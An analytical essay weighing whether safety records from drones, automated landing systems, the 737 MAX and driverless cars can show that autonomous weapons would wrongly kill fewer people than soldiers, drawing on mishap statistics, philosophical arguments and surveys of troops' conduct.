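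The two best-known American armed drones, the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, have crashed more often than crewed aircraft. The US Air Force calls its most serious accidents Class A mishaps. These destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cause damage above a threshold, now $2.5 million.

During its first twelve years, the Predator had 13.7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Its rate for 2009 to 2014 was lower, at 4.79, and the Reaper's rate over about the same period was 3.17. Two crewed fighters had lower rates still, 1.96 for the F-16 and 1.47 for the F-15.

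The difference later narrowed. Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021 Air Force says* (2022) gives a rate of 0.94 for all crewed Air Force aircraft in the 2021 fiscal year. The Reaper's rate that year was still almost twice as high, at 1.76. The accident record therefore counts against defenders of autonomous weapons who treat drones as automated aircraft.

This is not strong evidence for the critics either, because a person flies these drones. The pilot sees through cameras, often with a satellite delay, and cannot feel the aircraft move. Some accidents have nothing to do with control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* describes a Reaper whose propeller came loose from its only engine after a part failed. No pilot or software could have kept it flying for long. An air force may also accept more risk,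 and pay for fewer backup systems, when nobody is on board.

Experience explains some of the improvement. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that the Predator, the Reaper and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, had high mishap rates when new that fell sharply as operators got more practice. Comparing a new drone with a fighter that has been in service for decades therefore exaggerates the disadvantage of removing the pilot from the cockpit.

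A more useful comparison would be between drones that land automatically and drones that people land by hand. Air Force crews landed the Predator by hand, while the US Army's Gray Eagle, which the same company developed from the Predator, lands automatically. Their overall mishap rates cannot show which landing method is safer, because those rates also include engine failures and other accidents unrelated to landing. A fair test would compare accidents per landing for both drones in similar weather.

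The Air Force has since begun to land Reapers automatically too, which could allow a before-and-after comparison, but the Air Force's public data on Reaper mishaps stop at 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Automatic landing may well be safer, since it spares the pilot a difficult task with a poor view, but the public mishap rates do not establish this.

Mishap rates also don't measure how well anyone chooses targets. If a Reaper crew fires at the wrong house and then lands the aircraft safely, the flight adds to the total hours flown but not to the number of mishaps.

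### Aircraft that land themselves

Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, introduced a system in 2019 that can land a light aircraft when its pilot cannot. Once engaged, it chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency over the radio and lands. It first did so in a real emergency on 20 December 2025.

A twin-engined King Air with two pilots suddenly lost cabin pressure. Its emergency autoland system engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports that they chose to let the system finish the flight because they were in cloud, over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft.

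The automated radio message nevertheless announced "pilot incapacitated", according to a recording reported by Aeronaut.media. The mistake did no harm and probably erred on the safe side, since the controller cleared the aircraft to land. But the system landed the aircraft well while broadcasting a false statement about the people on board.

One emergency landing is too small a sample to show how reliable the system is. By the 95% confidence standard that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, one success rules out only a success rate below 5%. Garmin's true rate is surely far higher, given the testing that certification requires, but there have been too few emergencies to confirm it. More than 2,000 aircraft had the system by August 2026 (AIN, 2026), but pilots land them normally on nearly every flight, so the large fleet adds little evidence about emergencies.

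To support premise 1, Garmin's system would have to do better than a healthy pilot facing the same weather and the same fault. Even a long run of successful landings would not by itself show this, because Garmin built the system for occasions when the pilot is unconscious or dead, and almost any automatic landing is then better than none. The Denver landing comes closer to the required comparison because the pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves, but nobody knows how well they would have done.

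The Global Hawk, which does most of its own flying, has a longer safety record. It follows a programmed route and lands automatically, while a crew on the ground monitors it and can change its instructions. But its mishap rate also started high and fell as its operators gained experience, so its record partly reflects how well they operated it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

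In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings that were much too high. The MCAS software kept pushing the nose down and the pilots kept bringing it back up, until the aircraft hit the sea and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 another false reading set off the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. By Boeing's count, commercial jets had 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, in which 1,115 people on board died. These two crashes accounted for 346 of those deaths, or 31%.

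Pilots sometimes failed to correct the software's errors. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same problem, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the Lion Air pilots did not know about it.

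Boeing reports 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures for the MAX, compared with 0.08 for the previous models of 737. That comparison alone is weak evidence because the MAX rate is based on only two crashes, which implies about 7.4 million departures. At the older models' rate, one would expect 0.6 crashes over that many departures, and there would be two or more by chance about 12% of the time. The investigations are much better evidence because they traced both crashes to the same software acting on the same kind of false reading.

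One pilot's bad habit endangers only the flights that pilot makes, but the flaw in MCAS was present in every 737 MAX. A second aircraft crashed less than five months after the first. Regulators grounded the fleet for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. A software fix can also reach every aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the MAX had no further fatal crash of this kind through 2025.

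Accident categories can hide failures like these. Boeing classes the Ethiopian crash as a system or component failure, and Airbus excludes accidents caused mainly by such failures from its figures for loss of control. So the 91% reduction is good evidence that flight-envelope protection prevents pilots' errors, but it could leave out crashes that the software caused. The overall rates in the table include both kinds of accident. Airbus counts the MAX as generation 3, since its controls are mostly not fly-by-wire, so the two crashes also slightly widen generation 4's lead.

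The long fall in airliner accidents continued through the decade of the two 737 MAX crashes. The data support the claim that pilots with well-designed automation crash less often than pilots without it. They do not support premise 1 for flying, because they contain almost no comparisons between a machine flying alone and a competent pilot. Waymo's taxis provide much better evidence for that premise, even though remote staff can help them. If the aviation record supports any military use of software, it supports software that warns a soldier about a mistake or stops a shot, while a person still chooses the target.

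## Can a safety record from roads and airports be applied to killing in war?

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a machine would wrongly kill fewer people in war. Engineers design a driverless car to hit nobody, but a weapon has to hit some people and spare others, and crash figures do not measure how well a machine tells them apart. Defenders of autonomous weapons can still fairly ask why critics who accept software that risks lives on the road reject it on the battlefield.

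### The case for treating cars and weapons alike

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to driverless cars. Critics fear that a weapon could malfunction or be hacked, but so could a car, and a hacked car could drive into a crowd. Critics also ask who would answer for a wrongful killing when no person chose the target, and the same question arises when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. Philosophers who write about cars treat this as a problem to solve, while many who write about weapons treat it as grounds for a ban.

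Dombrovszki also doubts that telling civilians from fighters is any harder than driving in a busy city, where a self-driving car has to follow a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, and notice pedestrians where no pedestrian should be. He concludes that we should either welcome both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons or rule out both, though he says he is exposing a bias and not arguing for the weapons.

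This is a good argument against anyone who rejects autonomous weapons merely because software can fail or because blame would be hard to assign. Some of the parallels are weaker. He assumes the weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where a malfunction would probably harm only combatants. But a Russian drone that chose its own target killed three civilians in the attack on Zaporizhzhia.

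The police officer example also helps the critics more than he intended. The Waymo that tried to get around highway patrol cars in California failed at almost exactly this task, but the failure did not affect the company's injury rate. Working out what other people are doing, and why, matters far more in a firefight than on most car journeys.

Dombrovszki accepts that whether self-driving cars or autonomous weapons reduce harm is an empirical question. When he wrote, the answer for both was largely a forecast. Waymo has since published a long safety record, and no armed force has published anything comparable. Someone can now accept Waymo's taxis and withhold judgement on the weapons while holding both to the same standard of evidence.

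### A tolerated failure rate

Engineers design a bridge to withstand a certain load and range of temperatures, and perhaps any flood less severe than the kind expected once in 300 years. If a worse flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level and propose setting one for autonomous weapons.

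A drug with side effects is a closer parallel. If regulators accept that one in 1,000 patients taking the malaria drug mefloquine will hallucinate, one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, so regulators need figures for many patients. Simpson and Müller would judge weapons in the same way. They suggest, purely as an illustration, that it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Governments would have to test and license each type of weapon, and soldiers who used one outside its licensed conditions would be to blame for the resulting deaths.

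People who use a bridge benefit from it and accept the risk, but civilians on the enemy's side seem neither to benefit from autonomous weapons nor to have accepted the risk. Simpson and Müller raise this objection to their own argument with a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles walk everywhere, gain nothing from the cars and never agreed to the danger.

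Their answer is that these civilians are already in danger from human soldiers. A new dam could burst and drown the villagers below it, but they still gain if it prevents floods that would have drowned more of them. In the same way, civilians gain from autonomous weapons if the weapons lower their overall risk of wrongful death. That seems right but incomplete. Consent does not cleanly separate war from roads, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. But pedestrians in California have a government that can bar the cars from freeways, while civilians on the enemy's side have no say in the tolerance level that another country sets for its weapons.

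Simpson and Müller also deny that a lower total of deaths is enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The expected deaths would be

19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11.

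This saves 29 lives, but it makes a million people face five times their previous risk for the benefit of everyone else. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the other half. About ten people would die, but nobody's risk would rise. The benefits would be unequal, but the policy would be much easier to justify to each person affected.

They hold that autonomous weapons would be permissible in this respect if, like the second policy, they spared one side's soldiers while also reducing the danger to the other side's civilians. The civilians' risk must be both lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) sets a lower standard, arguing that states must deploy autonomous weapons even if they only match the average performance of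 systems with a human operator, partly because this would spare the operators psychological harm.

The stricter test is less crude than premise 3, which counts only the number of wrongful deaths. It is also harder to pass than it looks, because regulators would have to check the risk for each group of civilians. Suppose a weapon often mistakes farm tools for rifles but rarely makes any other error. The average civilian might be safer while farmers were in more danger than before, and the farmers could then make the same complaint as the million people in Lenman's example.

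The risk to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. If an army with autonomous weapons attacks twice as often, civilians are safer only if each attack is less than half as dangerous to them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the weapons might make states more willing to go to war, and they do not claim to have shown that using them is permissible all things considered. They also call it a "deep and difficult question" whether the weapons would lower the risk to civilians.

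### Does it matter that cars are not built to kill?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons are objectionable because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They saw that the same objection might apply to driverless cars, which may also have to "choose" whom to hit. They replied that manufacturers build cars for peaceful purposes and that lethal choices are rare for a car but would be constant for a weapon.

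They also distinguished three kinds of mistake. A soldier who mistakes a broom for a rifle makes an empirical mistake, because he has a fact wrong. A soldier who recognises a civilian and decides to hold his fire, but reacts too slowly to stop, makes a practical mistake. A soldier who sees that a man is surrendering and shoots him anyway makes a moral mistake. Driverless cars are expected to be safer because they make fewer empirical and practical mistakes, for instance by detecting a cyclist sooner and braking faster. A low crash rate is therefore no evidence that a machine would make fewer moral mistakes.

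Moral failings and performance failures sometimes overlap. Drunk driving is a moral failing that also slows reactions, and a driverless car avoids it. Arkin similarly argues that autonomous weapons would not act out of vengeance, but road data cannot confirm this, because drivers rarely have to decide whether someone is a permissible target.

Dombrovszki answers both replies about cars. He argues that because combatants are lawful targets, only accidental killings of non-combatants should count when comparing how often cars and weapons make lethal choices. He thinks the difference is then slight, though he admits that weapons still do worse. He also says that critics have not said how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, he suspects that people just dislike things made for killing. He adds that a state fighting a just war may use weapons, and may use autonomous ones to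 protect civilians and end the war sooner.

His reply about purpose succeeds as a moral argument, since an infantry rifle is also made for killing and few people conclude that soldiers may never carry one. His reply about frequency is weaker. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to the way a machine would kill anyone, including a lawful target, so leaving out combatants assumes that their objection is wrong. He also gives no figures for the difference he calls slight. But the three philosophers do not rely much on the distinction between weapons and driverless cars, and say they would not be greatly troubled if their argument ruled out the cars too.

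A driverless car's safety record does not transfer to weapons because the two have different purposes. A car has to avoid everyone, so its software does not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that cars are not weapons merely because someone can misuse them, and gives the example of an insurgent who removes or alters a driverless car's collision-prevention system in order to ram the gates of a military base. The example also shows the problem with relying on the safety record, since the insurgent has to disable software that helped to produce it.

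A car can also handle most uncertainty by slowing down. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) attributes half of the driverless-car crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist and the vehicle behind hits it. That share may be too high, because cars also get hit from behind when they stop for good reasons. But the result of such a crash is usually a dented bumper, whereas a weapon that detects a gunman who does not exist may kill whoever is there.

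Defenders can answer that a weapon also has a safe response, which is to hold its fire. It would then attack fewer civilians, but more of the enemy would escape and might kill someone later. Nobody can infer from crash statistics how much of that risk an army would accept. A stopped car can also wait for advice from a remote human agent, but Cummings points out that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully.

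### Counting wrongful killings

Crashes are fairly easy to recognise because they leave damaged cars, and often a police report, an insurance claim or an injured person who can complain. Waymo and its critics disagree about benchmarks and fault, but seldom about whether a crash took place.

An investigator can't count a killing as wrongful without knowing who the victim was and what he was doing. Suppose a drone kills a man in a field. He could have been a farmer, a fighter, or a fighter who had thrown down his rifle a minute earlier. The explosion may have destroyed the evidence, and the field may lie behind enemy lines. In many such cases nobody finds out. If the army relies on the drone's own classification, everyone the drone attacked as a combatant is recorded as one, so its error rate is zero by definition.

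An investigator also cannot simply count dead civilians, because the rule of proportionality permits some attacks on military targets that also kill civilians. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments of the information available at the time, not certainty about targets. A soldier can therefore kill a civilian by mistake without breaking the law, so a study that counted only proven violations would miss many mistakes.

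War also has no agreed equivalent of miles driven, and the choice of measure can determine whether machines or soldiers look safer. Suppose that in one month autonomous weapons make 100 attacks in a district, killing 80 combatants and wrongly killing ten civilians. In a similar district with the same population, soldiers make 20 attacks, killing ten combatants and wrongly killing four civilians. The autonomous weapons wrongly killed fewer civilians per attack and per combatant killed, but more per resident.

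- Per attack, the weapons do better, with one wrongful death for every ten attacks, compared with one for every five.
- Per combatant killed, they do better still, with one wrongful death for every eight combatants, compared with one for every two and a half.
- Per month, they do worse, with ten wrongful deaths instead of four.

An army would probably prefer one of the first two measures. A civilian in the district would care about the monthly figure, and so would Simpson and Müller, whose test concerns each civilian's own risk. The army could reply that a single month is too short to judge by, because killing eight times as many combatants might shorten the war. The figures alone cannot settle that disagreement.

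The human and machine error rates also have to come from matching conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* observes that a rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. Waymo's benchmark accounts for differences between districts. An army would need the human error rate for the same sort of district and the same enemy, and the enemy may have changed its tactics since anyone last measured that rate.

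### Enemies who adapt and faults that spread

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when snow or smoke covers a landscape that the software learned in sunshine. In a label shift, the classes look the same but their proportions change, as when families flee a town and the fighters stay. In a concept shift, things look the same but the correct label changes, as when pick-up trucks that carried vegetables under their tarpaulins last month now carry ammunition.

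Roads change too, as Waymo's trouble with construction sites shows, but few road users gain by deceiving a car, and pedestrians want it to detect them. A fighter who learns what a weapon's sensors look for has good reason to hide those features or to make something harmless look like a target. Simpson and Müller expect combatants to learn quickly which camouflage and tactics work against the weapons, and they expect some to use civilians as shields. Aviation is even less help as a comparison because Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, a task in which no opponent is trying to deceive it.

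Dombrovszki grants in a note that camouflage and mimicry are normal in war, but he thinks they do not affect the distinction between combatants and civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping it clear. Civilians and many regular armies do have that interest, but a guerrilla who survives by looking like a farmer does not. Dombrovszki himself lists fighters without uniforms among the hard cases.

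Even on roads, researchers know little about how driving software copes with deliberate deception. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers typically test the software in natural driving conditions. Cummings's analysis of the California crashes found that designers had anticipated the types of failure that caused only 17% of them. The other types were discovered after companies put the cars on the road.

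Disguises fool soldiers too, so none of this shows that machines would do worse. But it makes last year's error rate a poor guide to next year's, more so in war than on the road.

Copies of one program also share its faults, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Cummings reports that Waymo had to recall all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses. In war, a shared fault could make a good record misleading. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of firing on a certain kind of civilian lorry. We would expect about ten mistakes, and almost never more than 25 if the soldiers err independently. Now suppose that 1,000 weapons run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes them all fire on that kind of lorry. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

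The weapons could attack a great many other vehicles correctly without revealing whether the fault exists, because only an encounter with that kind of lorry would expose it. The contrast with soldiers is slightly overstated, since soldiers share training, orders and rumours, and do not err independently either. A single update could also correct the fault in every weapon.

### How 99% accuracy can go wrong

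A high accuracy figure can mislead even if it is correct. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are combatants, and software scans everyone, detecting 95% of the combatants and wrongly flagging 1% of the civilians. It would flag 95 combatants and 99 civilians, so more than half of the people flagged would be civilians.

The software flags 95 of the town's 100 combatants. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 civilians and correctly clears the other 9,801. It is therefore right about 95 + 9,801 = 9,896 people, or 98.96% of the town. Yet 99 of the 194 people it flags, or 51%, are civilians, so a weapon that killed everyone it flagged would kill more civilians than combatants. Software that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it would be right about every civilian.

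The result depends on the share of combatants in the population. If p is that share, d the proportion of combatants detected and f the proportion of civilians wrongly flagged, then

civilians as a share of those flagged = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

The software is the same in every row of this table, with d at 95% and f at 1%.

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged | Overall accuracy |
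|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 100 | 84% | 98.99% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% | 98.96% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% | 98.60% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% | 97.00% |

Overall accuracy is highest in the row where the flags are least reliable. A manufacturer that tested the software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians could truthfully report that 99% of the people it flagged were combatants, but in a town with 100 combatants, fewer than half of the people flagged would be combatants. This change in the proportion of combatants is called label shift, and it requires no change in how combatants or civilians look or behave.

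In the bottom row, the software would nearly meet the illustrative tolerance of one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, but in the town it would exceed that tolerance by a factor of about 100. To meet it there, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 10,400, instead of one in 100, while still detecting 95% of the combatants.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A soldier who wrongly flagged 1% of civilians would do just as badly, so the example does not show that soldiers are better. But an infantry patrol rarely examines everyone in a town, whereas drones with cameras might do so every day.

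Defenders have a good practical reply, which is to choose carefully where and when to use the weapon. The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. A commander could send it out only at night, when school buses are probably empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. The software would be no better at recognising a bus, but it would encounter fewer of them. The same reasoning favours using autonomous weapons over the open ocean, as Ramos accepts.

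The commander has to know who will be there when the weapon strikes, which may be hours or days after launch. Suppose a town has 1,000 fighters and 9,000 civilians, and 900 of the fighters leave before the weapon arrives. Civilians would then make up almost half of the people flagged, instead of 9%.

### What a fair comparison would need

A battlefield comparison as informative as Waymo's would need:

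1. Soldiers and weapons with the same kind of mission, in similar places and against similar enemies. Random assignment would be best, because commanders might otherwise give the weapons the easier targets.
2. A measure of exposure that researchers fix in advance. It should include each civilian's risk over time as well as mistakes per attack.
3. A record of every decision, including decisions not to fire. Without it, a weapon that overlooks most of the enemy could appear to be admirably careful.
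4. Independent investigators who establish who the victims were, without knowing whether a person or a machine chose the target.
5. Separate results for different places and groups of civilians, with an estimate of the share of combatants in each place.
6. Results from after the enemy has had time to adapt, reported separately for each major version of the software.

The number of attacks would also have to be large. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, a weapon would have to make about 300 attacks without a wrongful killing before we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of its attacks kills someone wrongly. For one in 1,000, it would have to make about 3,000 such attacks. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent, but attacks by copies of one program against one enemy are not.

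Armies could collect some of this data without letting the weapons kill anyone. They could run the software alongside soldiers, record which people it would have attacked, and later compare those records with what investigators found. Cummings recommends physical test ranges, because engineers who rely on simulation alone may never discover some failures. Engineers can use a range to measure how often the software mistakes a broom for a rifle, but actors playing insurgents have less reason to outwit it than real insurgents do.

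Sharing the results may be harder than collecting them. Cummings credits shared accident reports with solving many of the problems that automation brought to commercial aviation in the 1990s, and says that militaries do not share their performance problems. Since armed forces and manufacturers are the ones who can run the tests, this is a good reason to accept the division of labour in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, which asks opponents of a ban to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and supporters of a ban to prove their other objections.

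A fair comparison is most feasible for attacks on warships, because warships are hard to disguise and investigators can often identify them afterwards. In a town the enemy holds, investigators might not reach the bodies for months, if at all.

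## How well do human beings judge in combat?

Soldiers sometimes attack the wrong people, by mistake or on purpose. No army has published a figure for how often this happens, so nobody knows how well a machine would have to perform to do better.

### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin blames soldiers' atrocities partly on fear and vengeance. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots need only behave more ethically than actual soldiers under comparable circumstances, though he does not expect them to be perfect. He reasons that wars will continue and soldiers will keep breaking the law in them, so a robot that broke it less often would save civilians.

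In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that a robot could meet this standard without a human being's full moral faculties, and that armies might then have a moral duty to use it. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a duty to use precision-guided weapons. He writes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain," the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Kevin Jon Heller holds a similar view.

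Arkin expects robots to have six advantages:

1. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target.
2. It can carry sensors that outdo human senses, such as radar that penetrates walls.
3. It feels no fear or anger.
4. It need not share the human habit of fitting new facts to old beliefs under stress, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
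6. Working alongside soldiers, it could report their crimes, and its presence might deter some of them.

Soldiers could use equipment with better sensors, faster processing and the ability to report crimes, and still make the decision themselves, so these advantages do not require an autonomous weapon.

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft are already far from the fighting, so keeping people out of danger does not require autonomous weapons. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation that advises the military, studied air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to Common Dreams (2013), he found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft. This counts against the idea that people would judge well if they were not afraid for their lives.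 It does not show that safety makes crews careless, because the drones may have had harder missions.

Arkin says that robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and that engineers have yet to solve problems such as recognising who has surrendered. His laboratory had tested its "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, only in simulation. He expects such robots to be useful first in narrow missions in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. He supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards.

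### What American troops admitted in 2006

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. It was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

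| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

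Well over a third of both groups also thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary.

That last figure may be too low. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers separately and gives 13% for needless property damage alone. It also reports that 6% had hit or kicked a civilian and 37% had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces. It found that 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. By either figure, more than four in ten soldiers would not commit to reporting it.

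Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That cannot be true of all of them, given what some admitted in the same survey. But she was right to distinguish attitudes from conduct, since far more soldiers approved of torture than admitted to hitting anyone.

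The survey gives some support to Arkin's claim about anger. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as troops with low levels. But the same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat, and the angriest may have been those who had seen the most fighting. In a brigade that Warner and colleagues studied a year later, the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Once they allowed for combat exposure, post-traumatic stress disorder made no significant difference.

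A more serious weakness for Arkin's purposes is that the survey did not ask troops whether they had wrongly killed anyone, or how often they could have done so but did not. A soldier who kicks a farmer at a checkpoint has behaved badly, but he has probably not mistaken the farmer for a fighter. Such answers cannot establish how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, and therefore what error rate a robot would have to beat.

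Soldiers' conduct can also improve. Warner and colleagues assessed a 60-to-90-minute training session in which officers and sergeants discussed film clips with their own troops, including a scene from *Platoon* in which American soldiers search a Vietnamese village. The share of surveyed soldiers in the brigade who admitted to needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5% three months afterwards. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 58.9%.

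The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the improvement. Some soldiers may also have learned only which answers were expected. Still, if 90 minutes of discussion produced even half of the improvement, a robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform better-trained ones.

### Mistaken identity

Lewis, quoted on CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, distinguishes two main ways in which attacks kill civilians. In collateral damage, soldiers attack a target they consider valid and kill civilians nearby. In misidentification, soldiers attack civilians they mistake for the enemy. According to CNA (2018), misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

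In one case, soldiers in an area where coalition troops were attacked every day mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Just after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew fired on a convoy of women and children because they believed they were preventing an attack. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) points out that precision-guided weapons do not help in such cases, because they hit exactly the people whom the soldiers have wrongly chosen.

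CNA uses these findings to challenge the assumption that a soldier will catch what a machine would miss. At a UN meeting in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell that an apparent combatant was mentally ill. CNA replies that experience in Afghanistan gives no reason to think a soldier would reliably notice this either.

"About half" is a share of casualties, not an error rate. Misidentification could have caused half of the casualties whether soldiers misidentified their target once in every 20 attacks or once in every 2,000. Lawfare quotes a slightly different finding, from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, that misidentification caused half of all *incidents* of civilian harm. This is not an error rate either, because it leaves out the attacks in which nobody made a mistake.

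Friendly fire is useful evidence because soldiers have every reason to avoid it, and contempt for civilians cannot explain it. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, reports that it caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and armoured fighting vehicles lost. CNA puts the share of casualties at 17% in the main combat phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These percentages are high partly because Iraqi forces inflicted few losses, but they show that well-trained soldiers can fail to recognise their own side.

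Trabucco and Heller draw on psychological research to explain why. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure make people worse at combat tasks. A gunner who expects to see the enemy tends to notice whatever fits that expectation. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too, which is worrying because soldiers routinely carry rifles. Ramos gave his mistaken order to fire twenty hours into a firefight, after his platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. He doesn't blame exhaustion, but the conditions were about as bad as those the research describes.

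Trabucco and Heller argue that a comparison with machines would have to go task by task. To spare the women cutting grass, a soldier or a weapon has to recognise their clothes as civilian, see that they wear no insignia, tell grass-cutting from digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. A machine might be better than a soldier at recognising the sickle and worse at recognising the grass-cutting. Nobody has made such a comparison systematically.

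Not every civilian death should be counted as an error of judgement. *Mistakes in War* (2024) also lists attacks in which a civilian entered the target area after the weapon was released, and others in which a secondary explosion killed people nearby.

### The USS Vincennes

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

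The ship's radar and computers correctly showed that the airliner was climbing and that its transponder was transmitting a civilian code. But one crew member reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Members of the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed, although the ship's recordings show that it was still climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the incident.

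This is probably Arkin's best case. Software that acted only on the altitude and the transponder code would have held its fire, and no expectation would have led it to report a descent. But if a rule spared every aircraft transmitting a civilian code, enemy pilots could easily disguise themselves by transmitting one. The crew therefore had some reason not to treat the code as conclusive, even if they had no reason to report a descent.

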